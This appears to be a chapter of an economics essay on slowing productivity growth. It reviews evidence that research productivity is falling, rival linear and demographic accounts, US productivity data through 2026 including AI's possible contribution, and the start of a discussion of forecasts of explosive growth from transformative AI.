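Gordon and Cowen both argued that inventors had already made the most valuable discoveries. A list of past inventions cannot settle whether they were right, but research effort offers another test, because each new improvement should take more work if good ideas are running out. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2017), Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb measured how much work it took in computer chips, farming, medicine and the American economy as a whole.

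### How much research an improvement takes

Their method starts from a definition:

growth rate of a technology = research productivity × research effort

The first research models treat research productivity as constant. Bloom and his co-authors checked this by dividing growth by effort.

Most records of research effort are in dollars. The study divides this spending by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college, which gives the number of graduates the money could have hired. Dividing by consumer prices instead would be misleading because researchers' pay rises as the economy grows. A laboratory with the same staff every year would seem to be expanding, and its research productivity would seem to fall.

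| | Years | Rise in research effort | Yearly change in research productivity | Years to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chips | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | −6.8 percent | 10 |
| Corn, seed research | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | −9.9 percent | 7 |
| Wheat, seed research | 1969–2009 | 6-fold | −6.1 percent | 11 |
| Cotton, seed research and crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | +1.3 percent | |
| New drugs | 1970–2015 | 9-fold | −3.5 percent | 20 |
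| Heart disease, clinical trials | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | −7.2 percent | 10 |
| Whole American economy | 1930–2015 | 23-fold | −5.3 percent | 13 |

For chips, the measure of progress is the number of transistors on a chip, which doubled about every two years. Keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research in 2014 as in 1971. Estimates range from 8 to 26 times, depending on how much of the research at large conglomerates counts as chip research.

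Crop yields roughly doubled between 1960 and 2015, growing by about 1.5 percent a year. Medicine is harder to measure, so Bloom and colleagues estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates and divided them by the number of published clinical trials. For cancer, the years saved per trial fell from more than eight per 100,000 people in 1985 to just over one in 2006. But this ratio had risen between 1975 and the mid-1980s, so discoveries in a field can become easier for a time before they become harder.

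Chips and crops might be unusual, so the study also covers listed companies, using sales growth as a rough measure of new ideas. Among 469 firms observed over three decades, research productivity fell about ninefold. That sample excludes any decade in which a firm's sales shrank. A larger sample includes those decades, counting their growth as 1 percent, and still shows an eightfold fall.

For the whole economy, TFP growth measures progress. If research productivity halves every 13 years, research effort must double every 13 years to keep TFP growing at the same rate, which is a rise of about 5.3 percent a year (0.693/13). The country would need 14 times as much research after 50 years and 200 times as much after a century. Actual effort rose by only about 4.3 percent a year, and TFP growth fell by a little under half between the 1930s and the 2000s.

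The industry results count against Ha and Howitt's argument that research stays equally productive but spreads over more and more products. If they were right, research productivity should be constant within a single product such as corn, but it fell sharply in almost every case. Bloom and his co-authors acknowledge that research on entirely new products might still be as productive as ever if the effort devoted to it had not grown. They consider this unlikely because they see no reason why firms would hold that effort constant while expanding all their other research.

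Although chips improved far faster than the economy as a whole, their research productivity also fell faster because research on chips grew so quickly. A better comparison is β, the percentage by which research productivity falls for each 1 percent improvement in the technology. It is 7/35, or 0.2, for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. In the ideas equation, β is 1 − φ, so φ for the whole economy is about −2.4, far below the value of 1 assumed in the first research models.

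### Whether the measure of effort is right

Using graduates' earnings to calculate research effort could overstate its growth, and so the fall in research productivity. As more people go to college, the average graduate may become less able, so graduates' earnings would rise more slowly than the pay of a researcher of a given ability. Bloom and his co-authors repeated the calculation with GDP per person in place of earnings and found similar results. Cheaper computers tend to make the calculation understate the growth in effort, because a dollar spent on laboratory equipment now buys much more than it used to.

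Researchers may also duplicate one another's work, but accounting for this leaves most of the decline in research productivity. If doubling the number of researchers raises the effective amount of research by only 68 percent, research productivity in the whole economy halves every 17 years instead of every 13.

The estimate of β is less certain than the direction of the trend. It is one average growth rate divided by another, with no margin of error. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) surveys alternative methods, from naive calculations to Bayesian inference, and uses TFP as one of its test cases. The measure of research effort for the whole economy is also weak because it includes spending on software, books, music and films.

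### Wasted research and unsold ideas

Research productivity would also fall if companies spent more on research that was not meant to raise productivity. A drug company that patents slight variants of its own medicine to keep out rivals adds to research spending but not to growth. Bloom and his co-authors mention such defensive research as a possible cause, along with the decline in publicly funded research as a share of GDP. Policy could reverse either of these trends, but not a shortage of ideas.

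The calculation also cannot show that growth depended on the extra research. If companies spent more on research as they became richer, and the extra spending had no effect on TFP, measured research productivity would fall in the same way.

*Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas* (Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues, 2026) finds that American firms' patents per unit of research spending and staff rose on average over four decades. Firms whose patents grew faster also had faster growth in labour productivity, and that relationship stayed fairly steady. But the part of firms' growth that patents do not account for declined. This suggests that the problem lies in turning ideas into growth. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* similarly argues that ideas may have become harder to sell.

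The finding seriously challenges the claim that researchers are running out of ideas, but the amount of invention in a patent can vary. Firms may now file several patents where they once filed one. The steady link between patents and productivity is some evidence against this, though it comes from comparing firms with one another and so may not capture a change that affected them all. Even if Fort and her co-authors are right, the economy still gets less growth from each researcher than it did in the 1980s.

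### Whether constant percentage growth is the right standard

Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* questions the use of a constant percentage as the benchmark. If each researcher adds the same absolute amount to technology every year, that amount becomes a smaller percentage of the total as technology improves. Research productivity therefore falls by definition, even though researchers achieve as much as before. Bloom and his co-authors accept the point and write that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

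This objection explains only part of the decline. If each researcher kept adding the same amount to TFP while TFP grew by 1.5 percent a year, research productivity would fall by 1.5 percent a year. It fell by 5.3 percent a year, so the amount each researcher added fell by about 3.8 percent a year, halving every 18 years. For chips, the objection explains the whole decline. Each researcher added far more transistors in 2014 than in 1971, and research productivity fell only because progress was measured against a doubling every two years.

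### Philippon's straight line

Thomas Philippon of New York University thinks percentage growth is the wrong standard for the whole economy. In *Additive Growth* (2022), he claims that TFP grows by constant amounts. If TFP starts at 100 and rises by 2 points a year, its growth rate is 2 percent at first but only 1 percent when it reaches 200.

| Years | TFP, adding 2 points a year | Yearly TFP growth | TFP, growing by 2 percent a year | Output per hour with linear TFP |
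|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 2.0 percent | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 150 | 1.3 percent | 164 | 184 |
| 50 | 200 | 1.0 percent | 269 | 283 |
| 100 | 300 | 0.7 percent | 724 | 520 |

With capital's share at a third, output per hour grows one and a half times as fast as TFP, so people's absolute gains still get larger each year. But the percentage growth rate falls towards zero.

Philippon later tested the idea with Callum Jones and David López-Salido in *Is Growth Additive?* (2026). Since 1947, American TFP has risen each year by about 2.5 percent of its 1947 level. Its growth rate was therefore 2.5 percent at the start, half that after 40 years and about 1 percent after 60. A straight line fitted to 1947–83 predicts TFP up to 2019 well, while an exponential curve fitted to the same years ends far too high. On this view, the slowdown was predictable. But a straight line does not explain why TFP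 stood still between 1973 and 1981 or surged around 2000.

The main test compares how well the exponential and linear models forecast TFP. Starting in 1890, each model uses the data up to a given year to estimate the trend and the likely range of TFP ten years later. The model that gave the actual outcome a higher probability then gains weight. Callum Jones and colleagues began with a 90 percent weight on exponential growth. The weights barely moved until the 1970s, partly because growth sped up around 1930, which neither model had predicted. By 2022 almost all the weight was on linear growth.

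They also applied the test to 23 countries after 1950. In the typical country, the linear model's ten-year forecast errors were little more than half as large as the exponential model's. The linear model did worse in only one country, named in the text as Ireland, though the listed errors point to Greece. Most of these countries were still catching up in 1950, so their growth would have fallen even if the frontier had grown exponentially. The abstract of the NBER version of *Is Growth Additive?* makes a narrower claim, that the evidence is strong for the United States and the international data are consistent with the linear model.

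### Whether assumptions about errors explain the better fit

*Report likelihood ratios*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared a few weeks after Philippon's first paper. It gives a likelihood ratio of about 50 to 1 in favour of linear over exponential growth in American TFP since 1954, meaning that the data are about 50 times more probable under the linear model.

Most of that advantage comes from how the two models treat yearly shocks. In a simple linear model, shocks have a constant absolute size, so they shrink as a percentage of TFP as TFP grows, while in a simple exponential model the percentage stays the same. American growth became less volatile after 1954, which favours the linear model whether or not the trend itself is linear. When the post let volatility decline in both models, the ratio fell to 1.56 to 1. Someone who had thought the two equally likely would then give linear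 growth a probability of 61 percent.

The post also compared the models on British income since the thirteenth century, allowing each the same three breaks in trend. The comparison favored exponential growth by 3,742 to 1. According to the post, that figure may be unreliable because the software may not have found the best version of either model.

The 2026 paper answers part of this criticism, because its result does not depend entirely on assumptions about shocks. It still finds nearly all the weight on linear growth when it lets volatility change three times in both models. It also compares simple forecasts without probabilities, and the linear model's typical ten-year error for the United States is about a third smaller than the other model's.

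The tests are good evidence that growth has fallen since the middle of the twentieth century, but only moderate evidence that TFP rises by constant amounts. If the linear and exponential models both start from a growth rate of 1.5 percent, their forecasts differ by less than 1 percent after ten years. Most of the exponential model's extra error must therefore come from overestimating current growth, which would happen after any slowdown. Callum Jones and his co-authors also accept that they could not rule out a curve between linear and exponential.

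In his longer history, Philippon finds that the yearly additions to TFP increased in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. Over centuries, a series of straight lines, each steeper than the last, looks much like an exponential curve. Whether growth fades over the next 50 years therefore depends on whether there is another such increase, which the model cannot predict.

Linear growth also does not solve the research puzzle, as the 2026 paper acknowledges. If each researcher added a constant amount to technology, a 23-fold rise in research effort should have made the yearly additions 23 times as large, but they have been roughly constant since the 1930s.

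### Vollrath on smaller families and services

Dietrich Vollrath of the University of Houston attributes much less of the slowdown to technology. In *Fully Grown* (2020), he puts growth in American GDP per person at about 2.25 percent a year between 1950 and 2000 and about 1 percent a year between 2000 and 2016. He attributes roughly 0.8 percentage points of the difference to slower growth in human capital, in which he includes the number of workers and their hours, schooling and experience. He attributes another 0.2 points to the shift to services, and most of the rest to workers and firms moving less between places and industries.

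American women had about 3.6 children each in 1960 and fewer than 2 by the mid-1970s. This decline first raised growth in GDP per person, because families had fewer children to support, then lowered it once the baby boomers began to retire. If the share of people in work falls from 50 to 47 percent over 15 years, annual growth in output per person is 0.4 percentage points lower during that period.

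The shift to services lowers average productivity growth even if neither sector slows. Suppose productivity grows by 2.5 percent a year in goods and 1 percent in services. If goods make up 40 percent of output, average growth is 1.6 percent. If their share falls to 20 percent, average growth is 1.3 percent. Goods lose share because factories have made them so cheap that people spend more of their income on health care, education and travel.

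Vollrath calls both changes signs of success. Many women chose smaller families as they gained contraception, education and better jobs, and people who already owned enough goods bought more services. He also examines taxes, regulation and inequality, but finds little evidence that they caused much of the slowdown.

His dates make demography look somewhat more important than it was. The year 2000 was the peak of a boom, and employment was still recovering from the 2008 recession for much of the later period, so some of the drop in work reflected a lack of jobs rather than retirement. His account also concerns output per person, while Fernald and colleagues found that TFP explains the whole slowdown in output per hour after 2005. Smaller families do little to explain that slowdown. Small families are also not always a success, since surveys in rich countries often find that people want more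 children than they have.

### Growth with fewer researchers

In *The End of Economic Growth?* (2022), Charles Jones considers a slower and more lasting effect of low birth rates. He asks what his theory predicts if the population shrinks and the number of researchers falls with it.

If the number of researchers falls by a constant percentage d each year, the ideas equation implies that technology approaches a ceiling:

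final technology / current technology = (1 + β × g/d)^(1/β)

where g is the current growth rate of TFP. Researchers go on making discoveries, but there are fewer of them every year and each finds less, so the discoveries add up to a finite total. Suppose output per hour is growing by 1.3 percent a year, which implies TFP growth of about 0.87 percent. If β is 3 and the number of researchers falls by 1 percent a year, output per hour levels off about 90 percent above its current level. All future research would then add only as much as 50 years of growth at the current rate. With β at 1, output per hour would end up about 2.6 times as high as now.

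Growth would end even if research productivity were constant, because a shrinking group of researchers would produce less growth each year. Jones calls this outcome the "empty planet" because living standards stagnate while the population dwindles. Parents don't consider the ideas their children might contribute, so they may have fewer children than would be best for everyone. In Jones's model, a society that waits too long to raise its birth rate can't return to lasting growth even with the best policies.

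The United Nations projected in 2024 that world population would rise from 8.2 billion to a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, and that China's would fall from 1.4 billion to about 630 million by 2100. The Congressional Budget Office projected in January 2026 that US deaths would exceed births from 2030, leaving immigration as the country's only source of population growth.

The number of researchers need not follow these figures closely. China and India can still train many more scientists, and women were only about an eighth of the inventors on American patents in 2019. AI might also replace some of the missing researchers. A steady decline in research is therefore more likely late in the century than in the next few decades. But drawing on these reserves of talent would raise only the level of income, not its long-run growth rate.

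### What the accounts imply for the next 50 years

The table compares the three accounts, starting each with output per hour growing by 1.3 percent a year, as it did between 2005 and 2015. The row for Jones's theory uses a β of 3. Vollrath gives no 50-year forecast, so his row extends the example above until services make up 90 percent of output.

| | Yearly growth after 50 years | Total rise over 50 years |
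|---|---|---|
| Growth stays at its current rate | 1.30 percent | 91 percent |
| Vollrath: services rise from 80 to 90 percent of output | 1.15 percent | 84 percent |
| Philippon: TFP rises by constant amounts | 0.91 percent | 72 percent |
| Jones: research effort grows by 1 percent a year | 0.80 percent | 64 percent |
| Jones: research effort stays constant | 0.57 percent | 52 percent |
| Jones: research effort falls by 1 percent a year | 0.39 percent | 42 percent |

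Vollrath's account is the most optimistic because the causes it identifies eventually stop lowering growth. Ageing stops doing so once the share of retired people stabilizes, even at a high level, and average growth can't fall below the rate in services. But for GDP per person, ageing would lower growth in every row of the table during the coming decades. Jones's theory allows the widest range of outcomes. To keep growth at 1.3 percent, research effort would have to rise by about 2.6 percent a year. This is less than the historical 5.3 percent because slower progress also uses up the easier ideas more slowly.

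Even 50 years of output data alone might not be enough to tell these paths apart. Philippon's path and Jones's most pessimistic one differ by only 17 percent at the end of that period. Permanent shocks of 2.7 percent a year, the size Chen and Zivot estimated for the postwar United States, would typically leave output about 19 percent away from its expected level over the same 50 years.

Economists could test Jones's theory sooner in individual industries than in the whole economy. According to figures from Bloom and colleagues, the growth rate of transistors per chip would halve about 14 years after research effort stopped rising. If the whole economy were growing as slowly as it did after 2005, the same halving would take nearly 40 years.

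## 2020 to 2026: whether faster US productivity growth ends the stagnation

The years since 2020 are too few to tell these theories apart, but they include the steepest fall in output since the 1940s, followed by faster growth in American productivity. Some economists think this faster growth means the Great Stagnation is over.

### The pandemic as a test of the trend

American output fell by about 9 percent between the end of 2019 and the second quarter of 2020, the steepest drop in quarterly records going back to 1947. It passed its old peak early in 2021. In FRED's annual data, GDP per person in 2021 was within 1 percent of a trend line rising 2 percent a year from 2019, and in 2024 it was about 1 percent below that line. It had caught up by 2022 with a line rising 1.6 percent a year, roughly the pace of the 2010s.

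That is much faster than the usual recovery from a war or a banking crisis. But lockdowns left buildings, machines and skills intact, governments replaced much of the income that people lost, and no general banking crisis followed. The pandemic therefore shows that an economy can recover quickly from disruption, but it is weak evidence of what happens after lasting damage.

Other rich countries did worse. By the end of 2024, total output was about 12 percent above its level at the end of 2019 in the United States, about 5 percent in the euro area and about 3 percent in Britain, and it had hardly grown in Germany. Faster population growth explains only a few percentage points of the American lead. The pandemic probably explains little of the rest, since the euro area had also passed its pre-pandemic peak by the end of 2021. The jump in gas prices after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 hurt Europe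 far more than the United States, which produces its own gas. Baily, Kane and colleagues (2025) credit public and private research for America's faster productivity growth.

### Output per hour since 2019

Productivity figures from the pandemic are misleading. Output per hour grew at an annual rate of 10.6 percent in the second quarter of 2020, while the economy was collapsing. investingLive's *US Q3 prelim nonfarm productivity +4.9% vs +5.6% expected* (2020) explains that firms had furloughed low-wage workers, which changed the make-up of the workforce. In the next quarter, output grew at an annual rate of 43.4 percent and hours at 37.1 percent, according to investingLive's *US nonfarm productivity for 3Q (F) +4.6% vs. +4.9% estimate* (2020). Averages that start before the pandemic and end well after it avoid most of this distortion.

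| Period | Sector | Yearly growth of output per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1996–2004 | Business | 3.3 percent |
| 2005–2022 | Business | 1.5 percent |
| Early 2023 to mid-2026 | Business | 2.5 percent |
| End of 2007 to end of 2019 | Business, without farms | 1.5 percent |
| End of 2019 to third quarter of 2026 | Business, without farms | 2.2 percent |

The first three rows come from the Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco's *SF FedViews* (2026). The others are Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) figures reported in The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 2.1 percent, according to the BLS's *Productivity and Costs* (2026), so productivity growth is back at its postwar average but well below its rate in the boom around 2000.

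Output per hour rose about 15.8 percent between the end of 2019 and the third quarter of 2026. At the old rate of 1.5 percent a year, it would have risen 10.6 percent, so it ended the period nearly 5 percent above that path. By a similar measure, the gain from the 1995–2004 boom was about 14 percent.

Estimates for single quarters are volatile, and the BLS often revises them heavily:

| Quarter | Earlier estimate, annual rate | Later estimate |
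|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9 percent | 5.2 percent |
| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8 percent | 1.6 percent |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.3 percent | 0.8 percent |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4 percent | 2.1 percent |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6 percent | |

Mutikani, in *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*, reports that productivity grew 2.1 percent over the year to the third quarter of 2026. Three weeks after those figures were released, the Bureau of Economic Analysis raised its estimate of the quarter's GDP growth from 3.4 to 4.3 percent. Businesses outside farming produce about three-quarters of GDP. If the whole revision comes from their output, estimated productivity growth will rise from 3.6 to nearly 5 percent for the quarter, and from 2.1 to about 2.4 percent over the year.

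Revisions to hours matter as much as revisions to output. In March 2026, BLS (2026) lowered its estimates of hours worked for mid-2024 through the third quarter of 2025 and left output unchanged. The lower hours and a strong first estimate for the fourth quarter raised average productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0 to 2.2 percent. By August the average had fallen to 2.1 percent, and the strong third quarter brought it back to 2.2 percent.

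### Whether TFP has accelerated

The San Francisco Fed's *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) estimates TFP every quarter and adjusts it for how intensively firms use their workers and machines. A factory that runs its machines for longer and pushes its staff harder produces more per hour without any new technology. Its figures for the year to mid-2026 imply this breakdown:

| | Percentage points of growth |
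|---|---|
| Output per hour | 2.0 |
| More capital per hour and a more skilled workforce | 0.9 |
| More intensive use of workers and machines | 1.5 |
| Remaining TFP growth | −0.4 |

On these figures, better technology contributed nothing to the year's productivity growth. The adjustment is uncertain because researchers have to infer effort from other data. Adjusted TFP fell at an annual rate of more than 2 percent in each of the first two quarters of 2026. Technology is unlikely to have got worse that fast, so those estimates probably contain a large error.

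Official TFP growth figures, which do not make this adjustment, are higher. Wichita Liberty's *America's Economic Engine Is Still Running* (2026) gives BLS estimates of 1.5 percent growth in 2024 and 0.8 percent in 2025. Both are above the 0.4 percent average for 2005–18, but only the 2024 figure is close to the boom's 1.7 percent.

Another San Francisco Fed study, *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026), uses a statistical model in which the economy switches between long periods of high and low average productivity growth. Using data to the end of 2025, the model estimated a 57 percent chance that the economy was in a high-growth period when productivity was measured by output per hour, but only a 21 percent chance when it was measured by TFP.

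When the researchers used only data up to 1997, the results were similarly mixed, and labour productivity again gave the more optimistic reading, although a boom had already begun. So weak TFP figures do not rule out a boom. But false starts would also produce mixed results, and a comparison with one real boom cannot show how common false starts are. The estimates were also made before the weak TFP figures for early 2026.

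### Brynjolfsson's estimate and the J-curve

Erik Brynjolfsson argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that the gains from AI had become visible. He estimated that American productivity grew by about 2.7 percent in 2025, up from an average of 1.4 percent over the past decade (Ma 2026, *One of Stanford's original AI gurus says productivity liftoff has begun*). The Bureau of Labor Statistics had just cut its count of jobs added in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. If fewer workers than first estimated had produced a healthy rise in output, productivity must have grown quickly.

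The official figure turned out lower. The BLS first put productivity growth for 2025 at 2.2 percent, down from 3.0 percent in 2024, according to CME Group's *US*, and later revised it to 2.1 percent. One likely reason for the gap is that forecasters in February expected GDP to grow 3.7 percent in the last quarter of 2025, while Brown now puts that growth at 0.2 percent. Productivity growth in 2025 was still clearly above the average of the past decade.

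Brynjolfsson described 2025 as the start of a "harvest phase". The idea comes from *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), which he wrote with Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson. A firm that adopts a technology such as electricity or AI has to retrain its staff, reorganise their work and put its data in order. This takes paid hours and equipment, but the national accounts do not count most of the results as output, so measured productivity falls at first. Later the firm produces more by using skills and methods that the accounts do not count as capital. Measured productivity then grows faster than true productivity, and a chart of it looks like the letter J. In terms of TFP,

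measured growth = true growth + a × growth of hidden capital − b × growth of hidden investment

Hidden capital is the stock of uncounted skills and methods, and hidden investment is what firms add to it each year. The weight a is the share of income that hidden capital earns, and b is hidden investment as a share of output. In the early years, hidden investment grows fast while the stock is still small, so measured growth is too low. When hidden investment levels off, the stock keeps growing for a time, so measured growth is too high.

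Suppose 100 workers each produce one unit. Four of them then spend a few years redesigning everyone's work, and measured output drops to 96. When they return to production, each of the 100 workers produces 1.06 units. Measured productivity has risen 10.4 percent from its low point, but workers are only 6 percent more productive than at the start. Growth then returns to its old rate unless firms find another such improvement, so a harvest raises the level of productivity but not its long-run growth rate. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) describe a similar view of the boom that ended in 2004, that it was a one-time gain from installing computers.

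The J-curve paper estimated that, counting hidden investment related to computers and software, true TFP was 15.9 percent above the official figure by the end of 2017. The model is hard to test on AI in real time, because it is consistent with both weak growth during the investment phase and strong growth during the harvest. It also suggests that 2025 was early for a harvest from generative AI, since most firms were still starting to reorganise around it. Rock himself thinks that today's statistics more likely reflect the machine learning of the 2010s, according to Andrew McAfee in geekway's *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*. Syverson (2026) treats it as an open question whether AI will speed up productivity growth at all, and if so by how much and for how long.

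### The Congressional Budget Office's adjustment

Also in February 2026, the Congressional Budget Office (CBO) included AI's effect in its productivity forecast for the first time. The effect is small. The CBO expects AI to raise productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year between 2026 and 2036, according to the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank. Output in 2036 would then be about 1 percent higher than without AI (Fortune 2026). The CBO still expects total GDP to grow by only 1.8 percent a year, because it forecasts population growth of just 0.3 percent.

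*America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* (CSIS, July 2026), by the economist Philip Luck, warns against building such gains into budgets. Luck estimates that the government could borrow $2.2 trillion more over ten years than it expects if the recent acceleration proves temporary. But that sum corresponds to an error of about 0.7 points a year, under the CBO's rule that 0.1 points of productivity growth are worth about $300 billion. If only the AI adjustment is wrong, the cost is about $300 billion.

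### The case that the gain is temporary

Luck's main argument is that many firms hoarded labour in 2020 and 2021, keeping more workers than they needed because they expected demand to recover. As they later let hours shrink, output per hour rose without any new technology. He finds that annual growth in hours and other labour input was 1.3 percentage points lower than in 2013–19, while output grew about as fast as before. In the boom of the late 1990s, by contrast, output growth rose from a norm of about 3 percent a year to 5 percent.

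He also found that growth in hours worked later slowed the most in the industries that had kept the most surplus workers through 2021. None of six measures of exposure to AI, including one based on about two million conversations with the chatbot Claude, predicted in which industries growth in hours would slow or productivity would accelerate.

This is good evidence that AI had not transformed whole industries by 2024, when the detailed data end. It is weaker evidence that hoarding explains the acceleration. If an industry's hours were unusually high in 2021 for any reason, they would tend to return towards normal later. Hours can also grow slowly because fewer people are available to work. Older workers are retiring and immigration has fallen. REBusinessOnline's *U.S. Employment Falls Well Short of Forecasts, 6,000 Jobs Lost in November* reports that the unemployment rate was only 4 percent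 in November 2026, even though the economy lost 6,000 jobs that month.

The timing also counts against the hoarding explanation. If output per hour grew by 2.2 percent a year from 2019 to late 2026, and by about 2.4 percent from 2023 onwards, it must have grown by roughly 1.9 percent a year between 2019 and 2022. Productivity was therefore already above its old path when firms supposedly had too many workers. The end of hoarding may explain why growth sped up after 2022, but not why productivity is nearly 5 percent above the old path.

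Investment in data centres could also raise measured productivity growth for a time. GSFM's *Nonfarm Labor Productivity Growth* (2026), a note from an asset manager, points out that AI spending adds to output but needs few workers. When such activities make up more of the economy's output, average output per hour rises even if workers elsewhere become no more productive. The effect on growth ends when the investment stops expanding. It is also smaller than the spending suggests, because GDP excludes imports and American firms buy many of their chips and servers abroad.

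Finally, the government may be undercounting hours. The BLS corrects its monthly survey of employers against unemployment insurance records. The Productivity Institute's *Q1 2026* (2026) explains that many employers count unauthorised immigrants in the survey but leave them out of the insurance records, which require names and Social Security numbers. The correction would then remove people who are still working, making productivity look too high. Productivity growth would be overstated only if the undercount increased. The correction cut about 400,000 jobs for 2025, a quarter of a percent of American employment, so even if the entire cut was a mistake, it would have added only about 0.25 points to that year's productivity growth.

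### How much of the gain AI could explain

Output per hour has grown about 1 percentage point a year faster since 2023 than between 2005 and 2022, which adds up to about 3.5 percent by mid-2026. AI's direct contribution depends on how much work people do with it and how much it helps:

gain in productivity = share of hours worked with AI × gain in those hours

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that an AI assistant raised customer service agents' productivity by about 14 percent on average. The 34 percent gain that Marketplace (2025) mentions was at the upper end, for the least experienced agents. If people did 5 percent of all work with AI and were 15 percent more productive at that work, output per hour would be 0.75 percent higher, about a fifth of the amount to be explained. To explain all of it, they would have to do 23 percent of all work with AI.

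AI adoption was probably too low to explain the faster productivity growth. In 2023, when productivity was already accelerating, fewer than 5 percent of American firms told the Census Bureau that they used AI. The bureau later broadened its question, and the share answering yes to the new version rose from 18 to 22 percent in eight months, according to the Minneapolis Fed's *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use AI, so the firms that use it employ more than 22 percent of workers, but a firm counts as a user even if AI helps with only a few of its tasks.

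Gains in one task can also shrink before they reach the customer. Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Kehang Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 percent but software releases by only 30 percent, without a corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Someone still has to decide what to build, check the code and find users. Downloads are an imperfect measure of value because they miss software that firms write for themselves, and users may take time to find new programs. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that the whole economy will gain as much as single tasks do in studies.

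AI use varies widely between industries. It is highest in information, finance and professional services and lowest in fields such as mining and construction, according to the Economic Innovation Group, a think tank. Ma quotes Stephen Brown of Capital Economics, who thinks AI is contributing a lot in the technology sector, where output rose in the third quarter of 2025 while employment fell. His view is compatible with Luck's results if the gains are real but confined to a few industries.

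The direct gains from using AI therefore probably explain less than half of the acceleration. Investment in AI equipment also contributes, because more capital per hour worked raises labour productivity even before users benefit.

### The Brynjolfsson–Gordon bet

Brynjolfsson has a public bet with Robert Gordon that productivity in private business outside farming will grow by more than 1.8 percent a year on average from the first quarter of 2020 to the last quarter of 2029. The stake is $400, though Brynjolfsson told Marketplace that it was "more of a reputational bet". Gordon pointed out that growth had averaged only 1.1 percent in the 2010s. According to the blog irvingwb (2021), he still expected the pandemic to help slightly by speeding up the move to digital work.

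Brynjolfsson is ahead. Measured from the end of 2019, growth of 1.8 percent a year would raise output per hour by 19.5 percent in ten years. It had risen about 15.8 percent by the third quarter of 2026, so it needs to rise another 3.2 percent in the remaining three and a quarter years:

required yearly growth = (1.195 / 1.158)^(1/3.25) − 1 ≈ 1.0 percent

The BLS rounds its average to 2.2 percent, so the true requirement could be between 0.9 and 1.1 percent. The August figures gave 1.2 percent, so a single release changed the requirement noticeably.

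| Yearly growth from late 2026 to the end of 2029 | Average for the decade | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 percent, as in 2011–18 | 1.74 percent | Gordon |
| 1.2 percent, Gordon's long-run forecast | 1.87 percent | Brynjolfsson |
| 1.5 percent, as in 2007–19 | 1.97 percent | Brynjolfsson |
| 2.2 percent, as since 2019 | 2.20 percent | Brynjolfsson |

Gordon could therefore be right about growth from now on and still lose the bet. In August 2026, forecasters on Metaculus' *Will Private Nonfarm business productivity growth average over 1.8 percent per year* gave Brynjolfsson a 66 percent chance of winning, though there were only 14 of them. Brynjolfsson's chances look better than that after the November release, but a recession or a large revision could still make him lose.

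A win for Brynjolfsson would be limited evidence about AI, because the average includes the gains of 2020, before generative AI was in wide use. He could also win without productivity growth returning to its rate before the stagnation, since the 1.8 percent threshold is below the postwar average of 2.1 percent and far below the 2.7 percent of 1947–73.

### Whether the stagnation is over

Three and a half years of faster growth could still be luck. If productivity growth varies from year to year with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points, its average over that period has a standard error of about 0.8 points. The acceleration since 2023 is 1 point, little more than one standard error. At that size, it would have to last about nine years, until the end of 2031, to reach two standard errors.

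By late 2020, Tyler Cowen, who named the Great Stagnation, was writing that it might be ending, citing the new mRNA vaccines among his reasons. In *Why I think AI take-off is relatively slow* (2025), a post on Marginal Revolution, he guessed that AI would raise annual economic growth by about half a percentage point. He expects the industries that AI improves least to grow as a share of the economy, and people to remain a bottleneck. His guess is five times the CBO's adjustment. Added to the 1.5 percent productivity growth of 2007–19, it would give 2.0 percent, slightly less than the average since 2019.

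Faster productivity growth has so far barely raised the growth of GDP per person, which averaged about 1.8 percent a year between 2019 and 2024. Hours worked in business have grown by 0.4 percent a year since 2019, more slowly than the population. Stronger productivity growth is making up for this fall in hours per person, a reversal of the period after 1970, when rising hours partly made up for weak productivity growth. If hours per person fall by 0.4 percent a year, as Gordon expects, output per hour would have to grow by 2.4 percent a year to keep GDP per person on its 2 percent trend.

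## What steady growth and stagnation imply for forecasts of transformative AI

If productivity must grow by 2.4 percent a year just to keep GDP per person on its old trend, a forecast of 20 or 30 percent growth needs a very good argument. Some researchers think they have one. They expect transformative AI, meaning AI whose economic effect would match or exceed that of the Industrial Revolution. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson 2021) examines whether the record of economic growth rules out such a rapid increase. Davidson, who worked for the foundation then called Open Philanthropy, reports that his colleague Ajeya Cotra defined transformative AI as AI that makes gross world product, the combined output of all countries, grow by 20 to 30 percent a year. She put the chance of such AI at about 50 percent by 2050 and 80 percent by 2100. Davidson's threshold for explosive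 growth is 30 percent a year, which would double world output every 2.6 years, compared with 23 years at today's rate of about 3 percent.

### The argument from the trend

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, argued in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AI is unlikely to speed up growth. He said he had looked for the effect of computers and smartphones in GDP and could not find it, because each technology spread slowly and blended into the same exponential curve. He sees AI as a continuation of computing and expects it to blend in too. On this argument, electricity and computers did not permanently lift growth above 2 percent, so AI probably won't either.

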